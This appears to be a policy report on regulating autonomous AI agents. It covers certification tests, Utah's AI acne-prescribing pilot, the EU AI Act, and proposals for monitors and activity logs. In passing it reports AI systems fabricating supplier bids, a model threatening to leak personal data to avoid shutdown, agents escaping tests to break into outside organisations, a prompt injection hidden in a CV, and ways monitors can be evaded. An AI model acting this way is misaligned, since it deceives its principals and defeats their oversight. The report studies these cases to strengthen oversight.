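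The proposed test is an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a person gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent succeeds, and its level depends on the recorded help. An agent that actually waits for consent would stall in the first round, so the method can detect a real approval step.

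The method can misjudge an agent that never asks for help and often fails. Such an agent would miss the target in the first round, yet it operates at level 5 because nobody can correct it while it works. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but a certificate has to show how much the agent can do without help. A certifier should therefore also try to get the agent past its stated limit by refusing permission, not answering, or telling it that the user has already agreed.

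A certificate for a product with adjustable settings would also need to cover the most permissive setting. Many experienced users of Claude Code had switched to full automatic approval before Anthropic changed the default, so a certificate issued for the old default would not have covered their sessions.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has started to grade autonomy in a working product. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its AI writes first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can waive rules only with the agency that regulates the industry, and each agreement adjusts existing rules for one product for a limited, supervised period. Nolla's agreement runs for twelve months. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*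 (2026) disclaims any state endorsement of the product, and a patient whom the product physically injures can still sue under any law that the agreement doesn't waive.

The AI in Utah's pilot can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

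Feng and colleagues' levels don't capture this change well because they define the user as whoever makes the request. Here that is the patient, whose role stays much the same while the physician withdraws. The levels in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a technical scheme for controlling what agents may do, fit better. At level A2 an agent needs a human's approval, or an equivalent outside confirmation, before any action with real consequences, and at A3 it acts alone within fixed limits. Nolla's AI moves from A2 to A3 after the hundredth patient.

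How much the reviews can reveal depends on how common the errors are. If a share *p* of prescriptions is wrong and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table assumes that each patient has one prescription and that the physician recognises every error.

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 100 patients | Chance of at least one error in 500 patients |
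|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

A hundred correct prescriptions in a row would therefore rule out an error rate above about 3%, with 95% confidence. Five hundred would lower that limit to about 0.6%. Samples of this size are useful for detecting common mistakes, such as confusing acne with another skin condition, but are too small to rule out a dangerous error that affects one patient in several thousand. Physicians also overlook errors. If the reviewer noticed only half of them, the chance of finding a one-in-a-hundred fault among the first 100 patients would fall from 63% to 39%. Reviewing the prescription also cannot reveal some harms, such as a bad reaction three weeks later, unless somebody follows up with the patient.

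The stages also differ in what they prevent. During the first 100 cases, the physician can stop a bad prescription. Between the 101st and the 500th, the review may come too late to protect the patient but early enough to correct the system for others. The value of the weekly checks depends on how many prescriptions they cover. At 20 a week, a fault that affected one in a hundred would show up about once every five or six weeks. Replacing the underlying model would weaken the evidence from all earlier reviews, for the same reason that Feng and colleagues would make developers renew a certificate.

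Utah's earlier pilot, with a company called Doctronic, covers only renewals of existing prescriptions and counts reviewed cases separately for each class of drug. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, says physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each class, then a random sample of about 10%. Counting by class is the better design because it prevents a good record on common drugs from hiding a problem with a rarer one. If Nolla's first 100 patients were spread evenly over five treatments, each treatment would have only 20 reviewed cases, and 20 correct prescriptions would not rule out an error rate as high as about 14%. Still, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, which the Utah Department of Commerce answered in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

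### What the law of agency can offer

Estate agents, lawyers and company directors all act for somebody else, and economists and judges have studied for generations how that can go wrong. Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a co-author of the Science article, applies their work to AI in *Governing AI Agents* (2026). The paper uses the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

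The user has less information than the agent about what the agent is doing, a problem called information asymmetry. The agent that invented a four-person pricing team for one of Andon Labs' founders is an extreme example. The instruction also leaves much to the agent's discretion, including whether to sell counterfeit goods, write fake reviews or hire other agents, although most users would have views on all of these. A human agent also has a legal duty of loyalty, which means putting the client's interests first, but a shopping agent could favour products that earn its developer a commission, and the user might never notice.

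Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with agents that work at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. A commission motivates a salesperson who wants money, but an AI agent's motives, so far as it has any, come mostly from training that ended before the user started using it. If Cohen is right, a strong drive for reward is itself the danger. Monitoring is difficult when an agent takes thousands of steps in an hour. Asking it to explain itself may not help because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a model will produce a plausible account of its reasoning that may be false. Enforcement works on people because they fear losing their money or their job, but software has no money or job to lose.

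Kolt proposes three principles. Inclusivity means that an agent should consider people besides its user, since a perfectly loyal agent could still cheat everyone else. Visibility requires information about where agents operate and what they do. Liability places the legal consequences on people and companies because, unlike agents, they respond to them.

Liability is the hardest of these to apply. Reed and colleagues, lawyers at Queen Mary University of London, studied British and European rules for online platforms, personal data and finance. These rules are based on the assumption that a regulated company knows the risks of its activities and can control them. When a bank uses an agent, the model developer knows the model's weaknesses, another firm has adapted the model, and only the bank knows what the agent is for. A court may find that the bank could have foreseen very little. Reed and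 colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but extend regulation to its suppliers. They also consider supervision after the event too weak, because it finds failures after the agent has acted. Their argument favours controls that operate before or during the action.

### Limits built into the software

A company can instruct an agent not to spend more than $100, or it can give the agent a payment card with a $100 limit. The agent may misread or ignore the instruction, or a stranger may persuade the agent to disregard it. At the Wall Street Journal, two agents gave away their merchandise because they believed forged board minutes. A checkout system that blocked sales below cost would have prevented this.

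Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that agents in regulated work should have such limits built in from the start instead of added after deployment. They accept Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy and agency, but object that developers cannot safely set the two independently. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so it should be able to do less damage. Legal requirements for human oversight, such as those in the EU's AI Act, are another reason to limit more autonomous agents in this way.

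Safin and Balta therefore add five levels of agency to the five of autonomy. At the lowest level, an agent works only with the text it receives. In the middle, it can read outside sources but change nothing. At the top, it can make payments, submit final documents and take other actions that are hard to undo. An agent that reads new legislation and posts summaries for staff could run almost unattended. An agent that files procurement contracts without anyone's signature would be at the highest level on both scales, which they consider the hardest combination to deploy. Their diagram of acceptable combinations is a sketch that isn't based on measurements, so a regulator could not use it to set exact limits.

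They describe several ways to change an agent's position. A checkpoint makes it stop at a fixed step every time. Escalation lets the agent decide when it needs a person, which reduces interruptions but relies on the same judgment that people are trying to supervise. Developers can also withhold a tool, limit it to certain data, or hold the agent's changes as drafts until someone commits them. Utah's short list of treatments could work as a limit of this kind if the prescribing software rejected everything else, but it would offer much less protection if it were only an instruction to the model.

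Built-in limits are also easier to inspect. An auditor can check whether an agent has access to a bank account by looking at its permissions, whereas judging whether it would misuse the account requires predicting its behaviour. General tools are harder to limit this way, because a browser logged in to a user's accounts can do nearly everything the user can, and a command line can run any program the computer allows. Agents with these tools have to be limited elsewhere, for example at the bank, which could set a separate spending limit for agents. The limits also have to withstand an agent that is good at finding security flaws, so testers need to attack them with agents at least as skilled as the one being contained.

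## The European Union's AI Act applied to agents

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, applies to most AI products sold or used in the EU, including those of foreign companies, whereas Utah adjusts its rules one product at a time. Lawmakers negotiated the Act before agents were widely used, and it has no separate category for them. How the Act treats an agent depends mainly on the purpose its developer offers it for and on how capable the underlying model is. It gives far less weight to how much the agent does without approval, unlike the proposals to grade agents by autonomy.

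### How an agent falls under the Act

Almost every agent is an "AI system", which Article 3 defines as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings. That status alone brings few duties, and the demanding ones apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess. The second is to be intended by its developer for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and the courts. A program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter meets the second condition, while a shopping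 agent normally meets neither, even if it runs unattended for a week.

The Act regulates models separately from the products built on them. If a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, is as capable as the most advanced models, the law treats it as posing "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. An agent that runs on such a model is therefore subject to one set of rules for the model and another for the finished system. According to *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, a firm that only builds somebody else's model into its product has just the duties for the system.

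The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them by adopting amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues note that late technical standards were a key reason for the delay.

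Under the draft guidelines, a high-risk system already on the market before 2 August 2026 is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. How many older agents stay exempt will depend on whether regulators count a new underlying model or a new default for approvals as a significant change.

### Disclaimers and general-purpose agents

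Many general-purpose agents could screen job applicants if asked. Because the high-risk class depends on a system's intended purpose, a developer might hope to avoid that class by writing terms of service that forbid use in hiring.

Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, if a developer presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the agent's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer does not help if the advertising, examples or positioning promote the excluded use. For example, a company could not rely on terms that prohibit using its agent for hiring if its website shows the agent sorting CVs.

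Critics in the industry object that paragraph 12 would make nearly every general-purpose model high-risk, because nearly all of them can do something on the list of high-risk uses. The blogger abeldantas replies in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that capability alone is not enough, since a developer can avoid the classification by genuinely limiting those uses. The wording supports this reply. But paragraph 12 mostly concerns how a developer describes its product and does not expressly require the software to refuse to rank applicants, so a developer could exclude hiring in every document and still sell an agent that ranks applicants on request.

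In that case the responsibility moves to the customer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its "provider", the Act's word for a developer. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reaches the same conclusion about users of general-purpose systems. The 2026 amendments require the original developer to supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. An employer that adapts a system despite a sincere exclusion can therefore take on a developer's duties without any right to the developer's information.

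The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The consultation closed in July. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version.

### A hiring agent, step by step

Suppose a software company sells an agent that fills vacancies. The agent runs on a large AI company's language model and uses an outside job board and an outside service that supplies data for background checks. A haulage firm in Rotterdam buys it to hire warehouse managers. The European Commission has published examples of how it would classify hiring software, and the table applies them to each of the agent's tasks.

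| Task | Status as a separate product |
|---|---|
| Checks the advertisement for discriminatory wording | Not a listed hiring use |
| Chooses which social media users see the advertisement | High-risk |
| Searches professional networks and lists candidates | High-risk |
| Acknowledges applications by email | Exempt: narrow procedural task |
| Files CVs in a searchable database | Exempt: narrow procedural task |
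| Confirms a professional accreditation in an official register | Exempt: narrow procedural task |
| Gives each applicant a background risk score | High-risk; profiling rules out an exemption |
| Scores written answers and ranks the applicants | High-risk |
| Arranges interviews | Exempt: narrow procedural task |

The exemptions come from Article 6(3), and the law firm Freshfields points out that developers declare them for themselves. The software company could not qualify by splitting the agent into small, harmless-looking programs, because components that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system. The European Commission expressly extends this rule to agents. Filing CVs is exempt on its own, but not when the files are used in the ranking, as they are here. The interview scheduler might keep its exemption if it received only a list of names and had no influence on who got the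 job.

A system that ranks job applicants would still be high-risk if a recruiter reviewed every shortlist. According to the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change what a system is for, and human oversight is a requirement for systems already in the high-risk class. An agent that ranks applicants is in the same class whether its autonomy level is 1 or 5.

The duties then fall on different parties.

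| Party | Position under the Act | Main duties or rights | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents, inform firms that build on it (Articles 53 and 55) | August 2025 |
| Software company | Provider of a high-risk system | Meet the design requirements, register the agent, monitor it after sale, report serious incidents (Articles 9 to 15, 49, 72 and 73) | December 2027 |
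| Haulage firm | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint a competent supervisor, monitor the agent, keep logs, inform applicants (Article 26) | December 2027 |
| Job board and data service | Suppliers, with no category of their own | Whatever their contracts with the software company require | December 2027 |
| Applicant | Affected person | May complain to the national authority (Article 85) | August 2026 |

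No regulator has to approve the agent before it goes on sale. For hiring systems, the software company normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the Act doesn't require an outside audit. The company also has to decide whether its product is high-risk, which can be difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

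### Accuracy without a right answer

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently and to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. Article 9 also requires the developer to run a risk management process that covers dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use.

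Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy requires a correct answer, such as the identity of an object in a photograph. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance need, efficiency and local policy, and no single allocation is correct. Nor is there a single correct ranking of ten plausible candidates for warehouse manager. Consistency doesn't solve this, because developers usually measure it as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

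A good accuracy score can also hide unacceptable methods, as Claude Opus 5's record profit hid its fabricated supplier bids. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which a model working in a simulated company read in its emails that managers planned to shut it down. The model threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan.

The Act's defenders can reply that much of a hiring agent's work does have right answers. Testers can check whether it invented a qualification or overlooked a licence. They can send the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the rankings. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for bias, and the 2026 amendments let them process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct that bias. Robustness under the Act includes resilience to errors that arise from dealing with people,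 so it could cover an applicant who hides the sentence "rank this candidate first" in a CV. Forged board minutes like those that fooled the Wall Street Journal's shop agents would be a similar test.

These replies cover much of what could go wrong with one agent, but not harm that arises from many agents together. Gardhouse and colleagues mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense. In hiring, if most warehouses in a city used the same agent, it might reject the same person at all of them without any single employer's results looking unusual. Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and one software company may be unable to do much about its customers' combined effect.

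The standards meant to turn Article 15 into practical requirements offer metrics and methods, but they also don't set a level at which an agent is accurate enough to sell. This leaves room for sensible judgment about very different products, but two developers could choose different thresholds and both declare that they comply.

### Oversight of an agent that works alone

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Whoever oversees a system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

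Gardhouse and colleagues consider this naive. An agent's speed makes it hard to follow, particularly if it delegates work to other agents. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has foreseen the event that should trigger it. Reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may not be one after an email has been sent or a payment completed. Close supervision would also remove much of the reason for buying an agent.

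However, Article 14 requires measures that suit the risk, the context and the level of autonomy, not a person's approval of each action. A developer can meet that requirement by changing the design. The software company could let the agent read and rank applications at full speed but hold every rejection as a draft until a recruiter released a batch. Until then, the haulage firm could reverse any ranking. If a developer cannot find any such arrangement, it may not sell the agent for hiring under the Act. This is a deliberate limit on autonomy in sensitive areas, which lawmakers could want without foreseeing today's agents, though one can object that it is too strict.

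The Act is weaker on the duties of deployers. The haulage firm must appoint supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and it must suspend the agent if serious risks appear. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not clearly oblige the firm to carry out the oversight measures the developer specified. A defender would answer that Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which include those measures. This seems the more natural reading, but a recruiter can comply with it by clicking "release" without looking. Article 14 requires developers to make supervisors aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Given how many experienced users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval, awareness alone will probably not be enough.

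### Notices, logs and incident reports

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required developers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know it is AI, unless this is obvious. If the hiring agent interviews applicants by chat, it must identify itself as AI. This duty covers only interactions with people, so it does not require an agent to identify itself to a website. From December 2027, the haulage firm must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, even if they never interact with it.

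Articles 12, 19 and 26 require the software company to build the agent so that it logs events automatically, and require whichever firm controls the logs to keep them for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The software company must also keep its technical documentation available for ten years. Six months is short for a hiring dispute. An applicant who learned after eight months that the hiring firm had appointed only men might find that it had already deleted the logs. The technical documentation would describe the agent's design but not what the agent did with that application.

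Under Article 72, the software company must collect and analyse information about the agent's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to the national authority, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on sex discrimination. The company normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

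Reporting depends on a link between the system and the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this link can be hard to establish for an agent, because the model, a tool and a customer's settings may all have contributed. The Act partly allows for this by requiring only a reasonable likelihood of a link. After reporting, the software company must investigate, but the Act does not specifically require it to send the authority its findings.

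Their broader criticism is that regulators check on agents only at intervals. Regulators receive most of their information before a product goes on sale, and later updates can be periodic reports. By the time anyone reads those reports, an agent may have new tools, customers and a different model. Gardhouse and colleagues would prefer regulators to see how agents behave in use on a continuing basis.

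Under the Act, companies record continuously and regulators inspect when they have a reason. There is a case for this arrangement, because a live feed from every hiring agent would give the state the personal details of millions of applicants, and no authority could read it all. The Act also provides strong powers of third-party inspection, at least on paper. National authorities can demand documents and datasets, enter business premises without notice, acquire a product to take it apart and, under certain conditions, examine source code.

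These powers work only if something prompts an authority to use them, such as a complaint, a whistleblower or an incident report. But a rejected applicant sees only one rejection, and discrimination usually shows up only when hundreds of decisions are compared. The haulage firm and the software company have the data to make that comparison, but neither has much to gain from finding a problem. Regular sampling of logs by the authority would help more than another report from the developer.

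### Responsibility divided among firms

When the hiring agent ranks women below equally qualified men, the cause might be the model's training, the software company's instructions, misleading data from the background service or a criterion the haulage firm added. According to Reed and colleagues, suppliers may keep such risks confidential, may not realise they have created them, or may be unable to know about them because they arise only when several firms' components work together.

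The Act assigns a role to each firm, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that firms will get the information they need. The AI company must give firms that build on its model a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits. Under a lenient reading, a list of strengths and a few general warnings could satisfy this rule, and the firms building on the model have few ways to demand more. The firms that supply an agent's tools are neither model providers nor system providers, and the Act relies on contracts to make them cooperate. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models, may publish voluntary terms for these contracts.

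The Act avoids the worst outcome, in which every firm can blame another, by making the software company responsible for the compliance of the whole high-risk agent, including parts it bought. The company can refuse to buy a model or data service from a supplier that won't answer questions, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to answer. This works if several suppliers compete, but a small software company that depends on one of a handful of leading models has much less bargaining power.

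Enforcement is also divided between national market surveillance authorities, which supervise high-risk systems, and the AI Office, which supervises models. After the 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises both when the same company made the model and the system built on it. One regulator can therefore investigate a problem anywhere in a product such as ChatGPT Agent, whereas a problem with the hiring agent would involve at least two. The rejected applicant cannot sue under the Act but may have a claim under discrimination or data protection law.

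### The code of practice for models

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code with more than a thousand participants. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign.

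The code suits agents better than the rules for high-risk systems do. It requires developers to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must test a model with tools and a scaffold where these could bring out its abilities, and independent evaluators take part. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold the model back or add safeguards and assess it again. The developer then sends the AI Office a report on the tests and safeguards for that model.

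The code still leaves much to the developer's judgment. It lists safeguards for agents, such as methods of identifying them and tools for tracking incidents, but lets the developer choose which to use. It names evasion of human oversight as a source of risk but gives little guidance on preventing it and no specific measures for emergency stops. Discrimination is not among the four risks that developers must assess, so the company behind the hiring agent's model might test it thoroughly for help with cyberattacks and never test how it ranks CVs.

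### The Commission's powers and its first enquiries

For a year, the AI Office could not formally enforce the duties on model developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could only engage informally with companies until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them.

The Commission can now demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to correct a failure, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out how developers must give evaluators technical access and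 how a case proceeds, according to the summary accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had 125 employees in late 2025, spread over six units, several of which do no enforcement work. The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. Senior technical staff earn the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and far more in industry. The Commission can also draw on outside help. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Advisers on two-year terms can improve an evaluation, but AI Office staff still have to decide what to investigate and defend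 the result against a company's lawyers.

The first enquiries concern agents that escaped from tests. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. The AI Office then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said in Dublin that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, but did not name the recipients.

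On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

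The AI Office would learn more about these incidents by requesting documents than by evaluating the models. An evaluation might show that a model can break into a server, which the incidents have already shown. To find out why the test environments failed and how soon anyone noticed, the office needs the companies' logs, plans and internal messages.

### The research exemption

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on models and systems before they go on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), nobody knows how the exclusion applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

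Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. The Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions supports their argument, since it covers trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. A company that meant to keep its agent inside a simulation was not conducting such a test, even if the agent did real damage.

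Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission's position is that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's text also gives this argument some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission when they expect a model still in training to reach the threshold for systemic risk. Both provisions would be odd if the Act applied only after release. But a court could reconcile them with the exemption by holding that a developer must report on the development of models it goes on to sell, while the testing itself remains unregulated.

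The outcome of the dispute may depend on which models took part. The exemption covers only the period before a model goes on the market, so it would offer little protection if the tested version was already on sale in the EU. The victims' location could also matter, because the Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU's market and people. According to Stanciuc, the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

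If the companies are right, the Commission could act on a dangerous test only indirectly, for example by examining whether the developer's later risk assessment took the escape into account. Some lawmakers and legal experts are therefore asking whether the EU should amend the Act to cover models that are still being tested. An amendment could be limited to applying the duties on containment and incident reports to tests in which a model is able to attack outside systems.

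### Existing law in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its regulators apply existing laws. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has made its enquiries on that basis, and four regulators took the same approach in a joint statement on 30 October 2026.

Existing law has the advantage of applying now rather than from December 2027. A British employer that used the hiring agent today would have to comply with data protection and equality law. Data protection law also covers personal data whether or not the software handling it is on sale, so an agent that copied customer records during a test would raise the same questions as a finished product that did so. The EU's data protection law works the same way, and its regulators could use it even if the research exemption put the agent outside the AI Act.

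The drawback is that these laws regulate activities and contain few rules on how to build an agent. They apply most directly to the firm that uses the agent, which may know little about the model's weaknesses. In British finance, senior managers are personally accountable for their areas of a business. But when firms delegate decisions to agents, the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible, according to a 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority cited by Reed and colleagues. No general British statute requires the developer to build in automatic logs or a means of stopping the agent, whereas Articles 12 and 14 of the AI Act will require both in the EU.

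## Live monitoring and activity logs: a 2024 proposal and its successors

The EU requires high-risk agents to log events but leaves open practical questions such as how much detail a log should hold, who reads it, and whether anyone watches the agent while it runs. *Visibility into AI Agents*, which Chan and eleven co-authors presented at an academic conference in June 2024, addresses these questions by examining agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The paper sets out weaker and stronger versions of each measure but does not call for governments to adopt them at once. It suggests collecting more information where the risk is higher, so an agent trading shares might face monitoring at least as strict as human traders do.

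| Measure | Less intrusive form | More intrusive form | Who would hold the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A marker on important actions, showing that some agent is involved | A unique ID linked to a card with the agent's user, goal, tools and past incidents | The deployer that attaches it, and the banks, websites and others that receive it |
| Real-time monitoring | Automatic checks for clear rule-breaking, with nothing stored | Checks that combine many agents' activity, with reports to the authorities | The deployer and the providers of the agent's tools |
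| Activity log | Summaries, samples or important actions only | Every input, output and action, including reasoning and changes to memory | The deployer and the providers of the agent's tools |

### What testing misses

Chan and colleagues want information from real use because users and deployers change an agent after its developer has tested it, by giving it new tools and instructions. Rare misconduct can also escape tests by chance. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one run out of 100,000, where a run is one task from start to finish. The probability that 10,000 independent tests all come out clean is

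(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

so the developer has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. It would need some 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the problem even once. If customers then start a million runs a day, the same agent will misbehave about ten times daily. The calculation is generous to testing, because it assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, and a model that recognises a test may not.

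### What sets off an alarm

Real-time monitoring could catch some of those ten cases. Software has to do most of it, because agents act too fast and too often for people to follow. The software must decide at once, so it works best on clear violations, such as using a forbidden tool, exceeding permissions, leaking confidential data or passing a usage limit. Chan and colleagues would also flag agents that are gaining influence, even if they have done nothing wrong, because their failures would do more damage. The signs include a large payment, heavy use of computing power and many sub-agents (agents that the first one starts). The deployer could pause the action until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

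Some harm appears only when many agents act together. One agent that moves money quickly may be harmless, but thousands could overload a server or crash a market. Pricing agents whose prices rise and fall together may be colluding, although each looks normal alone. To notice such patterns, a monitor needs to know which agents dealt with one another, and identifiers can help show this. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while coordinating the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A monitor that judged each message separately could easily miss a plan spread over thousands of them.

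Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose ten out of a million daily runs involve serious misconduct, and a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless runs. It would raise about nine true alarms and a thousand false ones each day. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people. More than 99% of the runs they checked would be harmless, so they might well start to skim, just as many users stop reading an agent's requests for approval.

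The table compares this monitor with three alternatives. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | Real cases found per day | Runs people review per day | Share of reviewed runs that are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor described above | 9 | about 1,010 | 0.9% |
| A less sensitive setting that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.01% | 6 | about 106 | 6% |
| The first monitor plus a second automatic check, which keeps 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones | 8 | about 58 | 14% |
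| No monitor; people read a random 1% of runs | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.001% |

The advantage of a second check in those figures depends on its mistakes being unrelated to the first monitor's. Two monitors built on the same model may overlook the same things, as Anthropic suspected of its shop agent and the agent's supervisor.

### What a monitoring duty would have to specify

If a law only required a developer to "monitor" its agents, the developer could comply with any arrangement in the table, including the last. A useful law would define serious misconduct, state what share of it the monitor must catch, and specify how soon a person must look at an alarm.

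It would also have to specify whether the agent waits for the reviewer. Pausing every flagged run would interrupt about one harmless run in a thousand, which most users could probably accept. If the agent continues, the money may be gone before the reviewer opens the case. Asking the user to confirm the action saves staff time but doesn't protect against a user who is misusing the agent.

The share of misconduct caught is the hardest of these to check, because nobody knows about the cases the monitor missed. In the example, the monitor misses one case a day among nearly a million unflagged runs, and a random sample of practical size would probably miss it too. An inspector would have to plant known misconduct and count how many cases the monitor caught. If it caught 90 out of 100, its true rate for cases of that kind would probably lie between about 83% and 94%. Its rate for real misconduct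 could be lower, particularly if the agent had learned how the monitor worked.

Regulators should not treat a low number of alarms as a good result, because a developer can always get one by making the monitor less sensitive.

### How developers monitor their agents

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI monitors agents inside the company, using four automated layers followed by a human response. The lowest layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals as it works. Above it are a reviewer model, an investigating agent, and an automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people or models try to defeat the system. At least one company therefore already uses planted cases of the kind an inspector would need.

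OpenAI also wants to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do. If a developer trains a model to avoid setting off alarms, the model may learn to conceal misconduct instead of stopping it, and the number of alarms would fall either way. A legal duty could make this worse if it pressed developers to reduce the number of alarms. Keeping some monitors out of training would give an inspector a more trustworthy measure of misconduct.

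OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists close monitoring among the safeguards for models its own staff use. Chan and colleagues had argued in 2024 that visibility should extend to agents an organisation uses only internally. The attack on Hugging Face supports their argument, because the agents came from an OpenAI test, so a monitoring duty limited to products on sale would not have covered them.

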